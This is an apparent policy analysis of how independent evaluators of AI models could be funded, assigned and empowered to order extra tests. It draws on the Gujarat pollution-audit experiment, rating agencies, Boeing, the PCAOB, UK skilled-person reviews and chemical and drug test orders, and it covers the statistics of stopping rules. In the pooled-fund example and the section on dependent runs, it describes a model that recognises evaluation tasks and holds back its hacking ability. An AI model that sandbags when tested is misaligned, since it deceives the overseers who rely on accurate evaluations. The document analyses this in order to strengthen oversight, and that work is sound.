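Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an audit every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, for about a day each time, measures the pollution in the factory's air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. Regulators, auditors and factory owners all agreed that the reports were unreliable, even though auditors must renew their certificates every two years, may not audit a factory more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for false reports. A factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably inventing the numbers.

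Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 factories around the state's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, 240 of these factories went on hiring their own auditors. The other 233, which the researchers had picked at random, worked under new rules:

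- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. Factories under the old rules said they paid about 24,000.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
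- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of factories under the old rules. Auditors at these factories had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Under the new rules, the figure was 23 percentage points lower.

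Auditors under the old rules reported 7% of factories as over the limit for soot and dust, while the back-checks found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to pick one that passes without standing out. An AI authority with enough test results could look for the same bunching just below a danger threshold.

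Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory under the new rules than at one under the old rules. The new rules therefore changed how existing auditors behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones.

Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, a cut of 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts. The regulator treated those factories most harshly. In over 70% of cases where its own inspectors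 found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's power, compared with fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit. Accurate reports changed what factories did where the regulator was likely to act on them. An AI evaluator's honest report would have much less effect if it went to an authority with no power over release.

The researchers ran a second trial alongside the first, in which retired regulatory staff roughly doubled the number of government inspections, from two to four a year per factory. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), their report to the study's funder, gives a preliminary estimate that pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero, although inspectors cited more violations. The difference between the two trials' results could be due to chance,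 so it is only a hint that adding inspections does less than giving auditors better terms. Still, an authority that can order extra tests should not assume that the number of tests is what matters.

### How far the Gujarat result carries

This experiment is the best evidence on the question because the researchers assigned factories to the two sets of rules at random, so dishonest factories could not choose the old rules and leave the new ones to honest factories. No other case in this section has as good a comparison.

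The Gujarat researchers tested all the new rules as one package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, just when the bonus began, which suggests the bonus had some effect. The researchers also think the parts depend on each other. An auditor who faced no back-checks could keep the higher fee and still sell the factory a good report, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers if auditors weren't assigned at random. The study therefore doesn't directly support a pooled fund that copies only the payment rule.

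The central pool also held money the researchers had raised for the study, not fees from factories. The experiment therefore shows what happens when factories stop paying auditors directly, but not whether factories would resist a compulsory levy. It lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors.

Pollution readings are easier to check than evaluations of an AI model. A second team can repeat a chimney reading with the same equipment. A second team could also rerun METR's software tasks on the same checkpoint and catch a false score, but it would be less likely to catch a danger that neither team had thought to look for, or an ability that both had failed to draw out of the model.

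Random assignment also needs enough auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment. If AI had five qualified evaluators and five frontier developers, a yearly draw would assign a developer the same evaluator as the year before one time in five, and each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems from scratch. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive.

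AI evaluators also start from a better position than auditors who sold reports for less than the work cost. METR, which charges developers nothing, has published findings that developers must have disliked. Changing who pays might therefore improve AI findings much less than it improved pollution reports. The case for making the change now is that large commercial evaluators, which will need to be paid, are entering the field.

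According to 3ie (2019), which funded the research, Gujarat's regulator approved new statewide audit rules in 2012 and put them into force in January 2015. The rules include random assignment of auditors, a fixed fee paid by the factories, and rechecks by academics. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials decide who audits which factory. Because the rules cover the whole state, researchers no longer have a group of factories under the old system for comparison.

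### Credit ratings before the 2008 crash

Before the financial crisis, banks that had packaged mortgages into securities paid rating agencies to say how safe the securities were. As a result, according to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could take its business to another, and securities that contained risky mortgages received top ratings. When house prices collapsed, investors who had relied on the ratings lost their money.

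The story alone doesn't prove that payment distorted the ratings, since many people with no fee at stake also misjudged the housing market. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to showing this. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. Later downgrades were more likely where the two teams differed most. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

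Neither study assigned agencies at random, and agencies paid by investors also have customers to please. But the link with the amount of business at stake is hard to explain if the fee had no influence.

The ratings market was small, and its leading firms had valuable reputations to protect. Some economists expect reputation to keep auditors honest in such a market, because a well-known firm loses more from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation helps but point out that, without regulators watching, it did not keep the quality of American reports reliably high. A market of four or five licensed IVOs would have the same weakness.

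### Boeing's certifiers

The conflict of interest is greater when the evaluator works for the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Under Boeing's arrangement from 2009, the company selected, paid and managed these employees.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The House Transportation Committee's September 2020 report on the crashes described an internal survey that Boeing conducted in 2016, while the aircraft was being certified. Among respondents who certified designs for the FAA as Boeing employees, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

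The survey measured perceptions, and nobody asked the same questions of certifiers with a different employer. It also can't show that pressure caused anyone to miss the software fault. Boeing had not fully explained the software to the FAA, so an independent certifier might have missed it too. But a checker who is afraid to report pressure is unlikely to delay a launch, and Boeing had the survey results two years before the first crash.

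Congress changed the arrangement in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each employee who certifies on its behalf and give them an adviser from its own staff, and a company that interferes with their work can face penalties. Boeing still pays them. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the same law reported that Boeing had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed.

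### The US audit overseer

American public companies choose and pay the accountants who audit them. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors' work. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The reform added something like Gujarat's back-checks but let companies keep choosing their auditors.

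The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. It picks most audits because they seem risky and some at random. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the figures for the six largest firms.

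| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY attributes its record result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The overseer also changed a great deal over the same period.

The PCAOB is funded by a compulsory fee, so it is hard for an unhappy company to withhold its funding. The 2026 fee totals $306 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers the rest (Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*). But the SEC must approve the budget. It cut the total by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and cut the chair's salary by 52% and other board members' by 42% (Accounting Today's *SEC OKs slimmer budget and salaries for PCAOB*). The White House budget office also applied the automatic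 cuts that Congress had set for federal spending, although the money comes from companies. That cut was $20.6 million, which a slightly larger sum carried over from the previous year offset (Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending*). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the budget review "a crucial check" on the board's considerable power over audit firms and said the fee works like a tax on public companies (King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026)). His argument is reasonable because the board is not elected.

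Politicians and regulators have also acted against the PCAOB itself. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned that July at Atkins's request. The SEC has since replaced all but one member of the board.

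In June 2026 the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August the board was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has also proposed to drop a 2024 rule requiring the largest auditors to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In November it divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units, including a "Super Intelligence Unit" (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*).

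*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that the 2025 results may owe more to more lenient oversight than to better audits. The four largest firms' combined deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8%, while the earlier trend would have led to between 14% and 17%. The post puts the odds that luck explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. Firms can confidentially challenge a draft report before the PCAOB within 30 days, and can then ask the SEC for a review. The PCAOB dated two of the four reports 21 May, PwC's 12 June, and that of EY, which had improved most, 22 July. The post suggests that one or more firms may have persuaded the PCAOB to remove findings, but concedes that this is speculation.

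The older figures make the results less suspicious. The four firms' combined rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021 before it rose to 26%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, so 8% is low but not extraordinary. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved sharply, and they have less political influence than the four firms. But the board could have lowered the rate without removing any findings, by choosing less risky audits to inspect.

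Outsiders can't settle this question from one percentage. The PCAOB already picks some audits at random. If it inspected a large enough random sample the same way each year and published that result separately, changes in how it chose risky audits would not distort the trend. An overseer of AI evaluators could do this from its first year.

The compulsory fee has worked as a way to collect money. It has protected the PCAOB from the companies that pay the fee, but much less from the officials who approve the board's spending.

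### Reviews that a regulator orders and a firm pays for

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms, has a power close to an override. When it is concerned about something at a firm or needs more analysis, it can order a review by an outside expert, whom the law calls a "skilled person". The FCA always sets the scope, and the firm pays.

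The FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* shows that the regulator ordered 31 reviews in the year to March 2026, carried out by 11 expert firms. Twelve of the reviews were about financial crime and eight were about controls and risk management. Nineteen reviews finished during the year, at a total cost of £47.6 million, or an average of £2.5 million each.

The finished reviews varied widely in cost. FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) shows that three of them, which concerned insurers and insurance brokers, cost £624,784 in total, or about £208,000 each. The other 16 must have averaged roughly £2.9 million. A regulator using this power on AI developers would need to say in advance what kind of review it planned, because a firm could hardly budget for a bill anywhere between £200,000 and £3 million.

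Under this arrangement, the regulator doesn't need money in its own budget for each extra investigation, as a government testing body like CAISI would, so a cut in its funding doesn't stop it from ordering one. The firm also can't narrow the questions to save money. The FRONTIER Act's ad hoc assessments, which the Under Secretary could order and the developer would have to obtain, would work in much the same way.

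The FCA's power leaves one of Gujarat's problems in place, because the firm under review usually chooses the expert. It did so in 26 of the 31 cases, and the FCA appointed the expert itself in the other 5. British law requires the FCA to approve the firm's choice, which should keep out plainly unsuitable experts. But the experts are commercial firms, paid by the firms they review, and they may want other work from them. The 31 reviews were shared among 11 expert firms, so each also has a reason to keep the FCA happy. Nobody has compared the findings of the two groups of reviews, so it is unclear which pressure is stronger. If the FCA had chosen at random when to appoint the expert itself, its records would allow a small version of the Gujarat experiment.

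### A pooled fund with a protected reserve

In their paper on IVOs, Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would make AI companies pay into the pooled fund in advance. Each company's fee would depend on how much evaluation work its models were likely to need, with smaller companies paying less. A fund administrator would collect the money, assign the IVOs and pay them. The body that licenses IVOs would house the administrator but not manage it, and neither the IVOs nor the companies would have a say in how it is run.

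The paper proposes that IVOs bid for each job with a test plan. An independent committee would first check that the plan, staff and security were good enough, and only then compare prices. Where several IVOs qualified, the work could rotate among them. A company could object to an IVO that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick its own. Selecting IVOs by their qualifications suits AI testing better than Gujarat's random draw, because a team that is good at testing a model's hacking skills may know little about biology. But it also gives the committee discretion that a random draw would not, which the committee could use to favour particular IVOs.

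IVOs would receive payment at agreed stages, such as when they hand over the evidence and then the final assessment. Kalkar and colleagues rule out paying more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Gujarat's bonus would comply with this rule, because it rewarded readings that matched the back-check, whether the factory was clean or dirty.

The fund would have five accounts:

- core verification, for the planned evaluations;
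- a protected reserve, for repeating tests, responding to incidents and retesting;
- shared methods, training and help for new IVOs;
- public reporting of overall findings;
- administration, security, audits and appeals.

The protected reserve matters most for an override. The administrator would release money from it when documented evidence of risk met conditions fixed in advance. Neither the companies that paid into the fund nor the IVO that did the original evaluation could veto the extra work. The limit on the IVO matters because an evaluator that has just cleared a model has its own reasons for not wanting another team to check it.

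Some existing oversight funds depend on voluntary payments from the company being overseen. Meta pays for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove posts, through a trust that Meta cannot revoke. The trust began with $130 million for six years, but the board needs Meta to add more. Under a compulsory levy, a developer that disliked a finding could not respond by stopping its payments.

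A levy would not protect the fund from the government. Kalkar and colleagues want a publicly accountable body to approve the fund's budget and fees, citing the SEC's oversight of the PCAOB as the example. The SEC used that oversight to cut the PCAOB's budget for 2026. An official who wanted fewer surprises from AI testing could shrink the reserve without changing any rule about vetoes.

### A hypothetical request for three more weeks

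The paper gives no amounts or time limits for the fund, so every figure in this example is invented. Suppose five developers pay a total of $60 million into the fund in January. The administrator puts $36 million into core verification, $12 million into the protected reserve and $12 million into the other three accounts. Suppose also that the law bars developers from releasing a model until its evaluation is finished, since a fund alone can pay for more testing but can't make them wait for it.

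Developer A submits a new model. The administrator assigns the evaluation to Evaluator B, whose plan allows 20 working days and $1.5 million. The plan includes 50 hacking tasks, and a model that solves 15 or more will need stronger safeguards. By day 14 the model has solved only 6. Then B's staff read the model's working notes and see that it often recognises the tasks as tests. They remove the wording that reveals that they are tests and rerun the tasks, and this time the model solves 21.

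The result could mean that the model had been holding back or that the new wording made the tasks easier. B asks for 15 more working days and $900,000 to find out. It would spend $600,000 to build 50 new tasks with no sign that they are tests. The other $300,000 would go to Evaluator C, which would repeat the comparison without seeing B's results.

| Working day | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
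| 15 | B records the surprise and its request, with reasons and costs | B, which can ask but not approve |
| 16 | A objects and offers its own internal hacking tests instead | Nobody yet |
| 18 | The licensing body accepts the new scope and budget | The licensing body |
| 20 | Arbitrators rule that A's tests may be added but can't replace the new ones | The arbitrators, whose ruling is binding |
| 21 | $900,000 leaves the reserve, and $11.1 million remains | The fund administrator, under the published conditions |
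| 35 | B and C report | B and C, each on its own findings |

Developer A can argue at a hearing that the tests are unnecessary, but it has no veto, and it can't withhold payment because it paid in January. The other four developers have no veto either, although some of the money is theirs. B can't stop C from repeating B's work, even if C is about to show that the surprising result was a mistake. The licensing body and the arbitrators, neither of which has a model to launch, can both refuse the tests.

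Under the British arrangement, the regulator would have set the same scope and billed A $900,000. A might also have chosen Evaluator C, subject to the regulator's approval. This would be simpler to set up and would not rely on a reserve that could run out. But A would know that every surprise cost it money, and C would know that A was paying for the evaluation.

The reserve in this example would cover 13 requests of the same size. If each of the five developers released four major models a year, the planned evaluations would cost $30 million, which the core account could easily cover, and the reserve could fund extensions for about two-thirds of them before it had to be refilled. If all five developers shared the cost of refilling it, careful companies would pay for the problems of careless ones. If A had to replace the $900,000 alone, it would have a reason to fight every request. A sensible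 compromise would be to share the cost of problems that were nobody's fault and charge a developer for delays it had caused, for instance by sending a faulty checkpoint. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to set the rules for refilling the reserve in advance, which would at least avoid having that argument during an evaluation.

Evaluator B also gains from requesting an extension, which brings it $600,000 of extra work. The administrator could limit this incentive by paying only B's documented costs, with no profit margin, and by giving the extra work to C whenever C could do it equally well. Otherwise the fund would replace the evaluator's reason to please the developer with a reason to keep testing.

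## What should justify ordering more tests, and when testing should stop

Even with a reserve to pay for extra tests, an authority with an override has to decide when those tests are worth ordering. It must judge whether a finished test plan has left an important question open, and how much more evidence would answer it. Part of that decision is arithmetic, but the rest concerns who should control it and what reasons they should have to give. Regulators of chemicals and drugs have argued about these issues for decades.

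### What a clean result can support

If an evaluator runs a model through 300 independent trials and sees no failures, the evaluator can rule out failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence. A model that failed 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing all 300 trials. More generally, statisticians use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. The rule works because solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ ln(20)/n, and ln(20) ≈ 3.

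The test budget limits how low a failure rate a test can establish, even if no run fails. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and no later analysis can support that claim with only 300. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work on networks, aims to show a damage rate below 1%, so its test plan calls for a few hundred runs in each condition.

The price of a run varies widely between benchmarks. *CFAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on construction finance, and 200 runs would cost about $57 at the list price of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, or 28.5 cents each. In *Video2World* (2026), where agents build interactive simulations from videos, a run with Fable 5.1 costs about $14. The long software tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) cost an average of $48.40.

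| Clean runs | Failure rate ruled out | At 28.5 cents a run | At $14 | At $48.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | above 1% | $86 | $4,200 | $14,520 |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% | $855 | $42,000 | $145,200 |
| 30,000 | above 0.01% | $8,550 | $420,000 | $1,452,000 |

Even 3,000 long runs would cost only about a sixth of the $900,000 that Evaluator B requested in the pooled fund example. But the strongest models cost far more than the average. One pass over the long software tasks cost about $285 with the cheapest model and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra. Staff time may matter more than the cost of the runs. The long tasks took an average of 94 minutes each, so an evaluator running 100 at once could finish 3,000 in about two days. If a person then needed 20 minutes to check each record, checking them all would take 1,000 hours.

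These figures also assume that no run fails. A single failure raises the number of runs needed to rule out a 1% failure rate from about 300 to about 470. The number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the rate being ruled out, as *CORE-RL* (2026) shows for software agents in simulated environments.

### Why 3,000 runs may count as far fewer

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent and equally likely to fail. But AI evaluators usually write a limited number of tasks and run each one several times, and a model that handles a task safely once will probably do so again. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction. If each task has m runs, and results within a task have correlation ρ, the evaluator should divide the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 25 runs per task and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor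 is 3.4. An evaluator who ran 120 tasks 25 times each would have 3,000 runs, equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.34% instead of 0.1%. Kaur regards this as an approximation, but any positive correlation makes it easier to see no failures by luck.

Developers' published figures often mix different kinds of count. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares how several developers have reported tests with few or no failures. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google allowed 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the task's difficulty. An outsider can't put any of these numbers directly into the 3/n formula.

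Dependence between runs is worst when a model recognises the test. If it holds back a dangerous ability whenever it suspects a test, all 3,000 runs contain the same mistake. Test tasks may also differ from what users will ask. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within a set were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. That comparison covers ordinary use, so it doesn't show how well the prompts represent deliberate attacks.

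A low failure rate per run can still mean a high risk after release. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent attempts is 63%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has failed all ten tests of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results support a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the results support the same claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent would be no better at any step in real use than in the test.

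### Better tests instead of more runs

An extension should often pay for a better test, because extra runs of a weak one add little evidence about rare dangers. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures for an expert testing campaign that draws out harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the question is whether a model's harm rate is 0.1% or half that, one such campaign that finds nothing is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts that produce no harm. To estimate the first percentage for a real campaign, evaluators would have to try it on a model they know to be dangerous. Kaur writes that developers often build such models but almost never report how well their tests do on them.

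The amount of evidence an authority needs depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That regulator should release the model only when the evidence favours safety by at least 100 to 1. Showing to this standard that a model's harm rate is half of a given rate, rather than the full rate, takes 915 prompts with no harmful response if the given rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. For very rare dangers, the authority would do better to ask for other evidence, such as proof that safeguards or limits on access would contain the harm.

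### Testing without a fixed end

An evaluator who can extend testing will look at the results before deciding whether to continue. Ordinary statistical tests assume a sample size fixed in advance, and Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, note that looking early invalidates their error guarantees. If the evaluator applies a standard test with a 5% false alarm rate to all the data so far after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. With ten checks it is about 19%, and with 20 about 25%.

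A developer can also exploit repeated looks at the results. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time and the plan requires 300 clean runs in a row. If the developer may restart the count after each failure by announcing a fix, it will reach 300 in a row after about 1,900 runs on average, even if none of the fixes work.

The statistician Abraham Wald published a rule for when to stop testing in 1945. The evaluator chooses an acceptable failure rate, say 0.1%, and an unacceptable one, say 1%, then decides how often to tolerate failing a model with the first rate or passing a model with the second, say 5% each. The evaluator keeps a score that starts at 1. A clean run is slightly less likely at the 1% rate, so each one multiplies the score by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. A failure is ten times as likely at that rate, so each one multiplies the score by 10. The evaluator fails the model if the score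 reaches 19, which is 0.95/0.05, passes it if the score falls to 1/19, and otherwise keeps testing.

With these settings, a model passes after 326 clean runs. One failure raises the requirement to 581 runs, and two failures within the first 185 runs are enough to fail it. The evaluator may check the results after every run, because Wald's limits already account for repeated checks. A model with a true failure rate of about 0.4%, between the two chosen rates, could easily get either verdict. The test also has no fixed maximum length, so a test plan needs to add one.

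AI evaluators often revise their questions as they learn, but Wald's guarantee doesn't cover hypotheses that change with the data, as *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out. Newer "anytime-valid" methods are more flexible. The evaluator imagines a gambler who bets against a hypothesis at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so the evaluator can reject the hypothesis whenever that happens. The guarantee holds even when testing ends because the testing budget ran out, a case that *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) includes.

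*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method based on betting for deciding when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. After each session, the method updates an upper bound on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure, and testing stops when the bound falls below a chosen limit. In tests on records of real programming sessions with AI agents, the true chance started at around 15%, and certifying that it had fallen below 10% took about 3,000 sessions on average. When an AI judge did most of the labelling, people had to check only 896 sessions, but the method needed 8,943 sessions in all.

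They also prove that if the true chance of failure lies just below the limit, no valid method is guaranteed to stop within any fixed time, so an authority needs a maximum length for every extension. Their method doesn't account for how harmful each failure would be, and they acknowledge that sampling can't bound the expected harm when an extremely rare failure could be catastrophic.

### Who should control the stopping decision

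In Wald's procedure, one person pays for the evidence, decides when to stop, and bears the consequences. An AI developer and its regulator would divide these roles. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models that division with drug approval in mind.

In the model, a company wants approval for a product that may be good or bad. It pays for research, and everyone sees the results as they arrive. Approval benefits the company either way, but the approver gains if the product is good and loses if it is bad. Both would rather have their benefits sooner. The evidence raises or lowers their shared belief that the product is good. The approver says yes when that belief reaches a high threshold, and the company gives up when it falls to a low one.

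If approving a good product is worth 1 to the approver and approving a bad one is worth −9, the approver is indifferent between approving and rejecting when the chance that the product is good is 90%. Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of organising the decision.

| Control of the process | Evidence needed for approval | When the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The company makes one take-it-or-leave-it request | Just enough to make approval worthwhile, 90% in this example | Latest |
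| The approver can always ask for more | Most | Earliest |
| The approver fixes a standard in advance | In between | In between |

An approver who can always ask for more research sets a high standard, partly because someone else pays for the research. The company then abandons some products that further research would have shown to be good. If the approver instead commits in advance to a somewhat lower standard, the company has more reason to continue. Henry and Ottaviani show that both sides do at least as well under a standard fixed in advance as under open-ended requests.

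If research were free and delay harmless, a fixed standard would always lead to the right decision, while company control would let through too many bad products. When research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, company control produces more total benefit, because the approver ignores the company's costs and its gain from approval.

This is weaker support for leaving AI developers in charge than it may seem. Even under company control, the approver in the model can refuse approval, which outside evaluators of AI models mostly can't do today. The total also includes only the company and the approver, so harm to the public counts only to the extent that it affects the approver. A frontier developer that has spent billions on an AI model is unlikely to abandon it over another month of testing. The risk of discouraging research, which the model includes, applies more to a small developer,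 which the delay could ruin.

The finding about fixed standards applies better here. Under the MONITOR Act, an authority could withhold approval and keep asking for more evidence, much like the approver that has not committed to a standard. A test plan that states beforehand what evidence would be enough would commit the authority to one. McClellan, whose work Henry and Ottaviani discuss, found that the approver's best policy is to lower its initial standard as bad news arrives, to keep the company researching, but few safety regulators could defend that policy after an accident.

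### When regulators may order a study

US chemical law shows the problem with requiring too much evidence before a regulator can order tests. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could require a company to test a chemical only after finding that it "may present an unreasonable risk", that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to issue each requirement through formal rule-making. The EPA needed some evidence of risk before it could order tests to measure that risk. The Environmental Defense Fund and the National Wildlife Federation (2023), two environmental groups, argued in a court brief that the agency rarely had adequate or timely information under this system.

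In 2016, Congress gave the EPA a second way to require tests. The agency may order them directly when it needs new information for a risk evaluation, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. In a published statement of need, it must identify the missing information and explain how it used existing data, why any tests on vertebrate animals are justified, and why an order is better than a rule or an agreement. It must also consider the cost of the tests and whether laboratories are available to do them.

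In March 2022 the EPA ordered seven companies to test whether long-term exposure to a solvent, 1,1,2-trichloroethane, harmed reproduction in earthworms and birds. The companies' trade group challenged the bird test, which involved feeding the chemical to quail. In July 2024 Judge Karen Henderson wrote the opinion that struck down the order, *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). It was the first court opinion on the EPA's power to order chemical tests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA's Chemical Test Authority* (2024).

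The EPA had reasons for most of what it did, but many were in files that the companies saw only after they sued. Its scientists could explain why data on mammals didn't apply to birds and why the available computer models wouldn't help. A spreadsheet estimated the cost of the bird test at $288,283. The court refused to consider any of this, because an agency must justify an order with the grounds it disclosed at the time. Even the private files contained nothing about whether laboratories were available.

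The court accepted the EPA's main claims about its power, ruling that the agency could choose an order because it was quicker and could require the test without first showing how much of the chemical birds were exposed to. One of the three judges did not join those two parts. The court also wouldn't let the trade group add a consultant's report to the case, because the group hadn't used the EPA's process for submitting existing studies. Companies that receive an order can submit such studies within 30 days, or later with an extension, and the EPA had cancelled several testing duties after receiving them.

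The court ruled more than two years after the order and a year after the EPA's deadline for evaluating the solvent. An AI authority would need a faster review, by a specialist who could rule in days.

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, instead requires a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year to register it with basic safety data, and larger volumes require more. National authorities can then evaluate a substance that raises concern and propose requiring information beyond the standard list. Companies get 30 days to comment on the draft decision, and other member states can propose changes. If the states agree unanimously, the European Chemicals Agency adopts the decision, and otherwise the European Commission decides. Companies may appeal to the agency's Board of Appeal, and an appeal suspends the decision.

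The Board of Appeal has developed a proportionality test for these demands. The agency must give grounds for thinking that the substance poses a potential risk and that the risk needs clarifying. It must also show a realistic possibility that the new information would lead to better measures against the risk. The last condition is the most useful for AI because it rules out tests that would not change any decision.

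The FDA can require studies after a drug is on sale. Before 2007, it relied largely on promises companies made at approval. Congress then allowed it to require a study or clinical trial to assess a known serious risk, follow up signs of one, or look for an unexpected one when data suggest it could exist. To require this for a drug already on the market, the FDA must have new safety information. It can't require a study if routine reports and monitoring would be enough, or a clinical trial if a simpler study would do. The company must agree on a timetable and report its progress, and it can be fined if it falls behind without good cause. The drug normally stays on sale during the study, so this power suits risks that don't need an immediate answer.

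| Power | What the regulator must show | Effect on sales during the tests |
|---|---|---|
| US chemical rules since 1976 | Possible unreasonable risk, too little data, need for tests | None |
| US chemical test orders since 2016 | Need for information in a risk evaluation | None |
| EU substance evaluation | Potential risk, and a realistic chance of better controls | None |
| FDA studies after approval | For drugs on sale, new safety information that simpler methods can't resolve | Usually none |

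### A rule for ordering more AI tests

None of these powers holds back a product just because a study is unfinished. An AI override that delayed a release would be stronger than a chemical test order, so it needs tighter limits. But it shouldn't repeat the mistake of 1976 by requiring evidence of danger before anyone may test for it. The trigger should be a documented gap in the evidence, and a few kinds of gap would cover most cases.

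| Trigger | Example | What would end the extra testing |
|---|---|---|
| The test didn't measure what the plan said it would | The model cheats or recognises the tasks | A repaired test that reaches the planned sample |
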